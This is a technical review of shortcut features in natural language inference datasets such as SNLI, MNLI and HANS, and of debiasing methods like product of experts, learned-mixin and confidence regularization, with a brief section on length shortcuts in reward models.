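# What debiasing costs and what it gains: natural language inference models and reward models

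## Shortcuts in inference data and the tests that expose them

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, or neutral otherwise. Researchers have long treated the task as a general test of language understanding, because misunderstanding a word, the grammar or the situation can change the answer. In 2018 and 2019, however, several groups found that models reached high scores partly through shortcuts. Shortcuts are surface features that predict the label in the training data but do not determine it, such as a negation word or a large share of words common to both sentences.

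Debiasing here means changing the data, the training or the scores so that a model relies less on a shortcut, which is different from reducing social bias. In NLI models, it has tended to lower accuracy on ordinary test data while raising it on tests built against the shortcut. Reward models, which score the answers of chat systems, also have shortcuts, and debiasing them raises the same question about gains and losses.

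### SNLI and MNLI

Most of the work on NLI shortcuts uses two datasets. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the first, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with about 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each worker read the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions offered a model answer for each label, starting from the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

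- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

This produced 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more workers chose a label, and in 98% of those cases at least three of the five people involved agreed. So the labels are mostly sound, but the problem is which sentences people write when they have to produce three quickly.

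*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes the second dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI. The procedure was nearly the same, but the premises came from ten genres of written and spoken English. The 392,702 training pairs come from five of these genres: fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel guides. The "matched" development and test sets use the same five. The "mismatched" sets use the other five, including fundraising letters, face-to-face conversation and the report of the 9/11 Commission.

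*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) calls MNLI's mismatched examples out-of-domain, whereas *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) counts both the matched and mismatched sets as in-distribution, meaning held-out data that researchers collected in the same way as the training data. The second usage is the right one for a discussion of shortcuts, because only the source of the premise changes between the two sets. Workers wrote the hypotheses to very similar prompts throughout, so the same writing habits appear in both. The scores of BERT-base, the smaller version of a language model that Google released in 2018, support this usage. In the runs of Utama and colleagues, it reached 84.3% accuracy on the matched development set and 84.7% on the mismatched one.

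### Hypotheses that give away their label

A simple way to look for shortcuts is to hide the premise. Without it there is nothing to infer from, and because workers wrote one hypothesis per label, a classifier that always picks the most frequent label gets only about a third of the examples right. Gururangan's group trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that uses only single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) did the same with a recurrent network on ten datasets and beat the most-frequent-label baseline on six. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) reached the same conclusion about SNLI with a Naive Bayes classifier and a method modelled on significance testing. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reported hypothesis-only figures for RoBERTa,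 a stronger relative of BERT.

| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone (%) | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Recurrent network (development sets for MNLI) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| RoBERTa (development sets for MNLI) | 71.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

These figures are best read as lower bounds, because a better classifier may find cues that a weaker one missed. They also depend on the training run. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) reports only 61.8% on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI for a hypothesis-only BERT, lower than the fastText results. Poliak and colleagues point out that some of the success may be legitimate, because a hypothesis can be implausible whatever the premise, and recognizing that takes knowledge of the world, if not quite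 inference.

Much of it, though, comes from the workers' habits. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with each label, log[p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))], which is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than by chance. Entailed hypotheses had generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", or a vague "some" or "at least" in place of an exact number. Neutral ones had added detail, such as "tall", "sad", "favorite", or a clause of cause or purpose. Strong signs of contradiction were "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and in SNLI also "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. The instructions probably contributed, since their example of an entailment contains both "animals" and "outdoors" and their example of a neutral sentence ends in a purpose clause. Length also helps predict the label.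 The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

No single word accounts for much of the classifier's accuracy, since even the most telling words are fairly rare. The classifier reaches 67% by combining many weak cues, so deleting a short list of words would not remove the problem. Another argument against deletion comes from He and colleagues. Let b(x) be a surface feature of an example and y its label, with p denoting probabilities in the training data and q probabilities in the data a system meets later. The feature may be equally common in both, p(b(x)) = q(b(x)), while its link to the label changes, p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)). For example, a model needs the word "not" because it is part of the sentence's meaning, and the fault is in the learned rule that "not" means contradiction.

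### MNLI-hard

Gururangan and colleagues also used the hypothesis-only classifier, fastText, to split each test set into the examples it labelled correctly (Easy) and the rest (Hard). The Hard part of MNLI's test data, known as MNLI-hard, is a little under half of the total. DIIN, the best of the three full models they tried, scored 77.0% on the whole matched test set, 87.6% on its Easy part and 64.1% on its Hard part. Utama and colleagues report a smaller drop for BERT-base, from 84.6% on the full matched test set to 76.8% on its hard subset, and from 83.3% to 75.9% for the mismatched set.

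MNLI-hard is a challenge set, a test set built so that a named shortcut no longer leads to the right label. But it contains only examples that fastText got wrong, so the shortcut tends to point to the wrong label, and a model could in principle gain by learning to predict against it. Gururangan's group saw the same danger in training only on Hard examples, because dropping every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mainly in entailed and neutral sentences, where it becomes a new shortcut. The split also depends on a weak classifier. RoBERTa scores 62% from hypotheses alone, which suggests that a stronger model can still label a fair number of "hard" examples without the premise. Some of the drop may also come from examples that are harder to judge.

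### Word overlap and HANS

The other main shortcut needs both sentences. A quick way to write something that must be true is to take the premise and cut words out of it, and in SNLI the words of 8.8% of entailed hypotheses all appear in the premise, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. A model can therefore learn that shared words mean entailment. How far can such features go? He and colleagues trained a small classifier on the words the two sentences share, the words only the hypothesis has, the degree of overlap, the presence of "not" and the difference in length. It reached 76.7% on SNLI and 65.4% on MNLI. (It also used vectors for the words themselves, so overlap alone does not account for the whole score.)

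*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a challenge set for this shortcut called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers three heuristics that a model might use. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure. Each heuristic is a special case of the one before, but the dataset keeps their examples separate. In lexical overlap examples, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in subsequence examples, it is never a complete constituent of the premise.

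Each heuristic has five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template. That makes 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in all, half entailed and half not. The nouns and verbs make sense in any arrangement, so a model cannot solve a pair by spotting an absurd sentence. Where an example depends on how a particular verb behaves, that verb occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction needed.

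| Heuristic | Entailed pair | Non-entailed pair | BERT on entailed (%) | BERT on non-entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" | 99 | 4 |
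| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" | 98 | 16 |

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the distinction between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for its sentences. A model trained on MNLI still chooses among three labels, so McCoy and colleagues took its top choice and counted either neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. Chance is 50%, which is also the score of a model that always answers "entailment". BERT-base came close to doing so. Its six accuracy figures average about 55%, with near-perfect accuracy on the entailed half and about 12% on the non-entailed half. The three older models in the study scored even lower on the non-entailed half, mostly between 1% and 3%.

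The failure was uneven within each heuristic. BERT got 0% of pairs right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer above, but 39% when the premise joined two nouns with "and". It got about half right when the hypothesis repeated a clause after "if" or "unless". BERT's baseline score also varies between experiments. With the same size of BERT and the same training data, Utama and colleagues measured an average of 61.1% over five runs, about six points higher, so a gain on HANS is hard to interpret without the baseline from the same experiment.

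Confusing sentences alone probably don't explain BERT's lopsided errors. Mechanical Turk workers did find these sentences harder than MNLI, averaging 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for the same kind of worker on MNLI, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%).

### How 84% on MNLI fits with 4% on HANS

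BERT scored 84% on MNLI in the same study. The two results are compatible because MNLI has very few examples on which the heuristics fail. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and found 2,158 labeled entailment and 261 that were not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (for example, the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care"). A model can handle these by adding a crude rule about negation while still relying on word overlap. That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training pairs to train it not to rely on overlap.

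The scarcity of counterexamples also hides the error at test time. If they are as rare in the test data as in the training data, about one in 1,500, a model that gets every one wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of in-distribution accuracy. That difference is too small to distinguish it from a model that reads the sentences properly. The training loss also differs little between the two, so training does little to discourage the heuristic.

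BERT's design does not seem to prevent it from learning the distinctions that HANS tests. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set, about 8% of its size, BERT rose to roughly 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.4% against 84.1%). They acknowledge that the model may have partly memorised the templates, but it could evidently represent the distinctions once it needed them to fit the training data. This remedy requires someone to write the counterexamples, which is one reason researchers also looked for training methods that work on the original data.

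### Preference pairs and reward models

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a human rater or another AI model preferred. The model gives each answer a single score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula is usually used to turn scores into preference probabilities: P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises that chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores, any feature that tends to separate preferred answers from rejected ones will improve the fit, whether or not it makes an answer better. Length is the best-known shortcut of this kind. Raters often prefer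 the longer answer, in many cases because it contains more of what they asked for, and a model can learn to reward length itself. Like word overlap in MNLI, length usually points to the right answer. Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether the better answer in a pair gets the higher score, can therefore expose the shortcut only with pairs in which the better answer is not the longer one.

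## How debiasing changes what a model learns from each example

The methods below keep the original NLI pairs and change what the model learns from each one, rather than adding hand-written counterexamples. Most of them start with a bias-only model, a weak classifier that uses only the shortcut features. To capture the hypothesis shortcut, it is given the hypothesis without the premise. For word overlap, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a linear classifier with five features, including the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. The bias-only model then guides the training of the main model, and only the main model is used at test time.

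For a training pair with true label y, let b(k) be the bias-only model's probability for label k and p(k) the main model's. The main model produces a raw score, or logit, m(k) for each label, which the softmax function converts to probabilities, p(k) = exp(m(k)) / Σⱼ exp(m(j)). Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y). The gradient of this loss, which sets the direction and size of each training step, is p(y) − 1 for the true label's logit and p(k) for every other logit.

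Suppose the main model gives the true label a probability of 0.5 and the other two labels 0.3 and 0.2. An ordinary training step then pushes the true label's logit up in proportion to 0.5, and the others down in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. Debiasing changes this step by an amount that depends on the bias-only model's output. In a *solved pair*, the bias-only model gives the true label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. In a *counterexample*, it gives the first wrong label 0.9 and the other two labels, including the true one, 0.05 each.

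### Deleting and reweighting

The crudest method is to delete every pair that the bias-only model gets right and train on the rest, which He and colleagues tried as a baseline. This discards most of the data. One of their bias-only models, which ignores word order, scored 81% on SNLI's test set, so deleting the pairs it gets right leaves roughly a fifth of them. The model can also learn the reversed rule from the remaining pairs, the danger that Gururangan and colleagues saw in training only on Hard examples. ESIM, an older recurrent model, scored 22% on the SNLI test set after training on pairs left by this kind of deletion. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, so ESIM had probably learned to go against the cues.

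Deletion also treats a pair that the bias-only model barely gets right like one it is sure of. Clark and colleagues' reweighting baseline is more gradual, and multiplies each pair's loss by one minus the bias-only probability of the true label:

L = −(1 − b(y)) · log p(y)

The solved pair gets a weight of 0.1, so its push on the true label's logit is 0.05. The counterexample gets a weight of 0.95, so its push is 0.475.

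Another weight, 1/b(y), has a firmer justification. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats it together with the product methods described next. If the bias-only model is accurate, a fraction b(k) of the pairs with the same shortcut features have label k. Weighting each of those pairs by 1/b(k) gives every label the same total weight, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label. However, a few pairs then have a lot of influence, since the weight is 1.1 for the solved pair and 20 for the counterexample.

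### Product of experts and residual fitting

In a product of experts, the two models predict together during training. Their probabilities are multiplied label by label and rescaled to add up to one:

e(k) = b(k) · p(k) / Σⱼ b(j) · p(j)

The loss is −log e(y). In the two-stage versions used by Clark et al. and He et al., the bias-only model is trained first and then fixed, so this loss updates only the main model. He et al. call their method DRiFt (Debias by Residual Fitting). They add the main model's logits to the bias-only model's fixed logits and train on the sum, so the main model fits what the bias-only model leaves unexplained. This gives the same formula, because adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling the result.

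The gradient takes three steps to derive.

1. Write p(k) in terms of the logits. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every label and cancels, which leaves e(k) = b(k) · exp(m(k)) / Σⱼ b(j) · exp(m(j)).
2. The loss is therefore −log b(y) − m(y) + log Σⱼ b(j) · exp(m(j)), and its first term is a constant.
3. Differentiating with respect to m(k) gives e(k) − 1 for the true label and e(k) for the others.

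This is the ordinary gradient with the ensemble's prediction in place of the main model's. For the solved pair, the products are 0.45, 0.015 and 0.01, which sum to 0.475. The ensemble therefore gives the true label a probability of 0.45/0.475 = 0.947, and the magnitude of the gradient on that label's logit shrinks from 0.5 to 0.053. The main model learns very little from this pair, even though it gave the true label a probability of only 0.5.

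For the counterexample, the products are 0.025, 0.27 and 0.01. The ensemble gives the true label a probability of only 0.082, so the upward push on its logit grows to 0.918. The logit of the wrong label that the shortcut favours is pushed down by 0.885, instead of the 0.3 in ordinary training. If the bias-only model gives each label a probability of one third, the ensemble's probabilities equal the main model's, and training on that example is the same as ordinary training.

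The product also differs from reweighting later in training. Suppose the main model now gives the counterexample's true label 0.9 and the others 0.06 and 0.04. The ordinary push has fallen to 0.1, and a fixed weight can only scale it. In the product, the bias-only model lowers the ensemble's probability for the true label to 0.45, so the push is 0.55. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect for a two-label problem. When the bias-only model is certain and wrong, the main model keeps receiving gradient on pairs it already classifies correctly. When the bias-only model is certain and right, the gradient stops early.

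He and colleagues write the loss in a form that makes the incentive easier to see. Up to a constant, it equals −log p(y) + log Σₖ b(k) · p(k). The first term is the ordinary loss. The second falls when the main model puts its probability on labels to which the bias-only model gives little, so training rewards disagreement with the shortcut as well as correct answers. To soften this, Sanh and colleagues add the ordinary loss back with a weight of 0.3:

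L = −log e(y) − 0.3 · log p(y)

The push for the solved pair then rises from 0.053 to 0.203, so the main model still learns something from it.

Their other change was to the bias-only model, because researchers do not always know the shortcut beforehand. They used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, and trained it on the full MNLI pairs, expecting such a small model to learn mainly shortcuts. They then sorted 1,000 training pairs that it got confidently wrong. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment for 51%, most of which had sentences that shared at least five words. TinyBERT had therefore learned the two best-known shortcuts without being given them. But a small model also learns some useful things, and the product discourages the main model from learning those too.

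Some later work uses the term "product of experts" more loosely. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) weights each premise-hypothesis pair by roughly 1/(max b)^λ instead of multiplying predictions, where max b is the bias-only model's highest probability for any label. This weight doesn't depend on the true label, so it reduces the influence of a pair the bias-only model gets wrong as much as one it gets right with the same confidence.

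### A planted shortcut

In natural data, nobody knows exactly how well a shortcut predicts the label, so He et al. added an artificial shortcut to SNLI. They put a label name followed by "and" in front of every hypothesis. In training, this name matched the true label with a set probability (the cheating rate) and was random otherwise. In the test data, it was always random. Their bias-only model read the whole hypothesis, to imitate a researcher who suspects that the hypothesis contains a shortcut but doesn't know which cue matters.

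BERT and two older models, trained normally, kept their accuracy at moderate cheating rates but lost accuracy above 60%. At a 90% cheating rate, their accuracy was about 20% below the level without tags. The largest drop with DRiFt was about 5%. Sanh and colleagues ran a similar test on 20,000 MNLI pairs, with TinyBERT as the bias-only model. Once at least 60% of the tags were right, the product model again lost accuracy more slowly than the normally trained model.

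He et al. also worked out the limits of the method. In the best case, the bias-only model is certain about the pairs whose tag gives the answer away and assigns equal probabilities to the labels on the rest. The main model then learns nothing from the first group and trains normally on the second. Accuracy still falls at high cheating rates, but only because few informative pairs remain. A real classifier that sees only the tag cannot match this because it cannot tell an informative tag from a random one. At a cheating rate of 90%, it would assign the tagged label a probability of about 93% on every pair.

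The worst case is a cheating rate of 100%. A perfect bias-only model leaves the main model with no gradient, and an ordinarily trained model is not pushed to use anything except the tag, so both do no better than guessing on the test data. Fixing this requires new data, because none of the existing pairs separates the shortcut from the real task.

### The independence assumption and learned-mixin

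Clark and colleagues give a short argument from probability for why multiplying the two predictions should make the main model learn the real task. Let s be the shortcut features of a pair and r everything else in it.

1. By Bayes' rule, P(k | s, r) is proportional to P(k | r) · P(s | k, r).
2. Assume that s and r are independent once the label is known. Then P(s | k, r) = P(s | k).
3. Bayes' rule again turns P(s | k) into P(k | s) / P(k), up to a factor that is the same for all labels.

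The result is P(k | s, r) ∝ P(k | r) · P(k | s) / P(k). The bias-only model supplies P(k | s), so the main model has to supply P(k | r), the prediction without the shortcut, for the product to match the training labels. Clark and colleagues drop the factor P(k) for MNLI because its three labels are about equally common.

The second step is the weak one because it fails whenever something else in the pair indicates how reliable the shortcut is. Clark and colleagues built a version of MNLI, called Dependent, to test this case. In 80% of the pairs, they put a token at the start of the hypothesis that matched the label nine times out of ten, and a "0" at the end. In the other 20%, the first token was random and the last was "1". The bias-only model received only the first token, but the main model received both.

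On pairs ending in "1", the bias-only model still relies on the first token, which no longer carries information about the label. The main model can detect these pairs from the "1" and reduce the training loss by offsetting the bias-only model's expected error. It assigned the label named by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% for a model that ignored the token. Training with the product therefore replaced reliance on the shortcut with a tendency to predict against it, and the bias-only model is not there to balance that tendency at test time.

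Real data probably contain milder versions of this. McCoy and colleagues counted the exceptions to the word-overlap rule in MNLI, and about half of them contain negation. A main model can therefore use negation to predict when a bias-only model based on overlap will be wrong.

Clark and colleagues' answer is learned-mixin, which lets the main model decide for each pair how much the bias-only prediction counts:

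e = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(v · h(x)))

Here h(x) is the main model's last hidden layer, which it uses to compute its answer, and v is a vector learned in training. The formula for g keeps it positive, so the model cannot reverse the shortcut's predictions. Setting g = 1 gives the plain product, and g = 0 gives ordinary training. For the solved pair, g = 2 would cut the push from 0.053 to 0.003. On the Dependent data, g settled at 0.00 for pairs where the first token was random and at about 1.91 for the others. The average probability for the label named by the token was 34.5%, close to one in three.

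This freedom has an obvious risk. If g goes to zero everywhere, the main model can use the shortcut as before, and Clark and colleagues saw it come close. On a reading comprehension task with misleading sentences added to the test passages, g averaged 0.13. They therefore added a penalty to the loss:

R = w · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)), with H(z) = −Σₖ z(k) · log z(k)

H is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. Setting g = 0 makes them equally likely, so the penalty pushes g up, and its average on the reading task rose to 5.16. The weight w needs tuning, and the chosen values ranged from 0.005 on synthetic data to 2.0 on the reading task. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these values using test set results, so the scores for the version with the penalty are somewhat inflated.

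They also built two simpler versions of MNLI. In Indicator, the first token matches the true label 80% of the time. In Excluder, it matches only 3% of the time, so the token mostly rules one label out. The main model was a recurrent network similar to ESIM. The table gives its accuracy on test pairs with random tokens.

| Accuracy with random tokens (%) | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
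| Ordinary training | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting by 1 − b(y) | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary training on random tokens | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The Excluder column shows a limit of reweighting. The bias-only model gives the true label about 50% on almost every pair, so reweighting gives nearly all pairs the same weight and changes little. The product uses the bias-only model's probabilities for all three labels. Suppose the bias-only model gives 0.485 to the true label, 0.03 to the label that the token rules out and 0.485 to the third, while the main model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as before. The ensemble then gives the excluded label 0.026, so training does little to lower the main model's own 0.3, and the main model probably learns little about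 what the token means.

None of the methods matches the score in the last row, even though the bias-only model is given exactly the right feature. Debiasing also lowers scores on test data where the tokens are as informative as in training. On such data for Indicator, the ordinary model scored 86.5% and the product 81.3%.

### When the bias-only model's probabilities are wrong

Even if the independence assumption holds, the bias-only model has to be well calibrated, meaning that labels it rates at 80% should be right 80% of the time. Xiong and colleagues show that with either the product or weighting by 1/b(y), the main model with the lowest training loss gives each label k a probability proportional to P(k | s, r) / b(k). So any error in b ends up in the main model. Learned-mixin has no such formula for its best solution, because g also changes during training.

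Suppose entailment and non-entailment are equally common labels, and that for one pair, word overlap alone makes entailment 80% likely while the rest of the pair makes it 30% likely. Together they make it 63% likely, so an ordinary model answers "entailment". Dividing by the correct bias-only probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, returns the probability to 30%, so the debiased model answers "non-entailment". If the bias-only model underestimates the effect of overlap and gives 0.6 and 0.4, the division leaves 53%, and the main model still answers "entailment" because of the overlap.

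Overconfidence in the bias-only model causes the opposite error. Suppose the rest of the pair makes entailment 70% likely, in agreement with the overlap, but the bias-only model gives entailment 95% when it should give 80%. The main model then gives entailment only 33% and rejects a correct answer because the shortcut supported it.

Xiong and colleagues prove that, once the calibration error passes a threshold, a larger error makes the debiased model agree less often with the answer that the rest of the example supports. They also found that commonly used bias-only models for MNLI and for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, were poorly calibrated. They therefore correct the bias-only model's probabilities before training the main model. The simplest correction is temperature scaling, b = softmax(z/T), where z are the bias-only model's logits and T is a single number fitted to the labels. They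 also tried Dirichlet calibration, b′ = softmax(W · log b + c), which fits a matrix W and a vector c. The corrections improved accuracy on challenge sets for both tasks.

### Debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, went back to weighting and added an exponent γ that controls how steeply the weight falls:

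L = −(1 − b(y))^γ · log p(y)

With γ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with γ = 1 it is Clark and colleagues' reweighting. The default is γ = 2, which gives the solved pair a weight of 0.01 and the counterexample a weight of 0.90. The weight depends only on b(y), so if b(y) is about the same for every pair, the weights are too, and the Excluder problem should remain at any γ.

The next table shows each loss applied to the two example pairs. The ratio between the columns matters more than the size of the values, because a different learning rate would rescale them.

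| Method | Loss for one pair | Push on true label, solved pair | Push on true label, counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −log p(y) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deletion | none if b favours y, otherwise −log p(y) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight 1 − b(y) | −(1 − b(y)) · log p(y) | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Weight 1/b(y) | −(1/b(y)) · log p(y) | 0.56 | 10 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | −(1 − b(y))² · log p(y) | 0.005 | 0.45 |
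| Product of experts | −log e(y) | 0.053 | 0.918 |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the main and bias-only models at the same time, both for this loss and for their own version of the product. When the models share a sentence encoder, the researchers block the bias-only model's gradient from reaching it, because that gradient would train the encoder to represent the shortcut better. As a baseline, they use RUBi, a method from visual question answering that multiplies each of the main model's logits by a number between 0 and 1. Its loss is L = −log softmax(m · sigmoid(f))(y), where m and f are the logits of the main and bias-only models.

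They also extended both methods to several shortcuts at once, with one bias-only model for each. The product becomes e(k) ∝ b₁(k) · b₂(k) · … · p(k). The focal loss computes a single b(y) from the average of the bias-only models' logits. The two methods behave differently when only one shortcut is present. If the first bias-only model gives the solved pair's true label a probability of 0.9 and the second gives every label 1/3, the second model doesn't change the product, and the push stays at 0.053. In the focal loss, the second model lowers b(y) from 0.9 to 0.68, which raises the pair's weight tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10.

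### Softening the target

All the methods so far reduce what the main model learns from solved pairs, sometimes to nothing. Utama and colleagues wanted to keep these pairs in use, and their confidence regularization changes the answer that the model is supposed to give. First they train a teacher, a model of the same kind as the main one, in the ordinary way. Then they flatten its probabilities t(k) by an amount that depends on the bias weight β = b(y), and train the main model to match the result:

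S(k) = t(k)^(1−β) / Σⱼ t(j)^(1−β)

L = −Σₖ S(k) · log p(k)

Suppose the teacher assigns the three labels probabilities of (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) and the bias weight is 0.9. Raising each probability to the power 0.1, which is one minus the bias weight, gives 0.990, 0.766 and 0.704. Dividing these by their sum gives a target of about (0.40, 0.31, 0.29). With a bias weight of 0.05, the target stays near the teacher's output, at about (0.89, 0.08, 0.04). With a bias weight of exactly 1, each label would get a probability of one third.

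The gradient for each logit is now p(k) − S(k). If the main model gives the true label a probability of 0.5 and the softened target is 0.40, the gradient is 0.10 and training lowers that logit slightly. The true label is still the most likely one in the target, because flattening doesn't change the order of the labels. The model therefore still learns which label is right for a solved pair, but with low confidence. The product of experts gives it almost no information about such a pair.

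The formula has a weakness, because the true label affects the target only through the bias weight β. If the shortcut misled the teacher on a counterexample, β is low, so the teacher's wrong answer passes to the main model almost unchanged. This may be rare, since the teacher was trained on the same pairs and probably fits most of them.

Training on a teacher's probabilities, known as distillation, can make a model more robust on its own, so Utama and colleagues tested distillation and flattening separately. Distillation without flattening raised BERT's HANS score by 3.3 points. Using the flattened probability of the true label only as a weight on the ordinary loss raised it by 4.2. The full method raised it by 8.0, so a good part of the improvement, perhaps two fifths, may come from distillation rather than from countering the shortcut.

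## Where the loss of in-distribution accuracy comes from

Debiasing usually lowers BERT's in-distribution accuracy on MNLI by between zero and four percentage points, according to measurements mostly from 2019 to 2022. The loss has three possible causes. The main model may get too little training signal from the pairs that the shortcut solves. The bias-only model may also use information that belongs to the task, which the main model then fails to learn. Or the shortcut may help predict the label on data collected in the same way as the training data, in which case any model that ignores it must lose some accuracy.

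### The size of the loss

He and colleagues measured the loss of in-distribution accuracy for BERT, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, a simpler network that compares the words of the two sentences and ignores their order. They used three bias-only models, of which one used only the hypothesis, one used the words of both sentences without their order, and one used the overlap features described earlier. They trained each main model with each bias-only model twice, once with the product of experts and once on the pairs left after deletion.

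| Accuracy (%) | SNLI, BERT | SNLI, ESIM | SNLI, Decomposable Attention | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, ESIM | MNLI, Decomposable Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.8 | 88.0 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 |
| Product, hypothesis only | 89.8 | 86.3 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| Product, words without order | 84.7 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 56.3 |
| Product, overlap features | 86.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 68.9 | 58.8 |
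| Deletion, hypothesis only | 71.2 | 70.3 | 67.0 | 65.5 | 63.0 | 57.5 |
| Deletion, words without order | 35.8 | 22.2 | 27.1 | 54.9 | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| Deletion, overlap features | 46.3 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 51.7 | 37.4 | 34.6 |

With the product, BERT generally lost more accuracy when the bias-only model was more accurate. On MNLI, it lost 0.2 points with a bias-only model that scored 52.5%, 2.8 points with one that scored 65.4%, and 2.4 points with one that scored 66.1%. On the other dataset, it lost 1.0, 4.3 and 6.1 points with bias-only models that scored 61.8%, 76.7% and 81.2%. This pattern fits all three causes, because a more accurate bias-only model removes more training signal, has probably learned more about the task, and predicts more of the labels.

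Deleting training examples lowered BERT's in-distribution accuracy by at least 19 points. The losses in the deletion rows are larger than having less data would cause by itself, because some models also learned to predict against the cues.

The weaker main models lost much more accuracy than BERT. Clark and colleagues found the same difference when debiasing for word overlap. Product of experts lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points for BERT and 2.1 for an older recurrent model. Learned-mixin with its entropy penalty lowered it by 0.3 points for BERT and 4.2 for the recurrent model.

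Utama and colleagues trained BERT five times with each method, using the same bias-only model throughout. Their learned-mixin includes the entropy penalty at its default weight. In the next tables, ± is the standard deviation over the five runs. The MNLI organisers limit submissions, so the test scores come from a single run of each method, the one with the median challenge-set score.

| Debiased for word overlap, accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Learned-mixin | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
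|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched dev | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 84.0 ± 0.2 | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 84.3 ± 0.1 |
| Matched test | 84.6 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| Mismatched dev | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 84.4 ± 0.3 | 83.1 ± 0.3 | 84.8 ± 0.2 |
| Mismatched test | 83.3 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 72.4 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 73.3 |
| HANS, subsequence | 52.7 | 54.1 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
| HANS, constituent | 57.9 | 63.2 | 69.6 | 67.2 |
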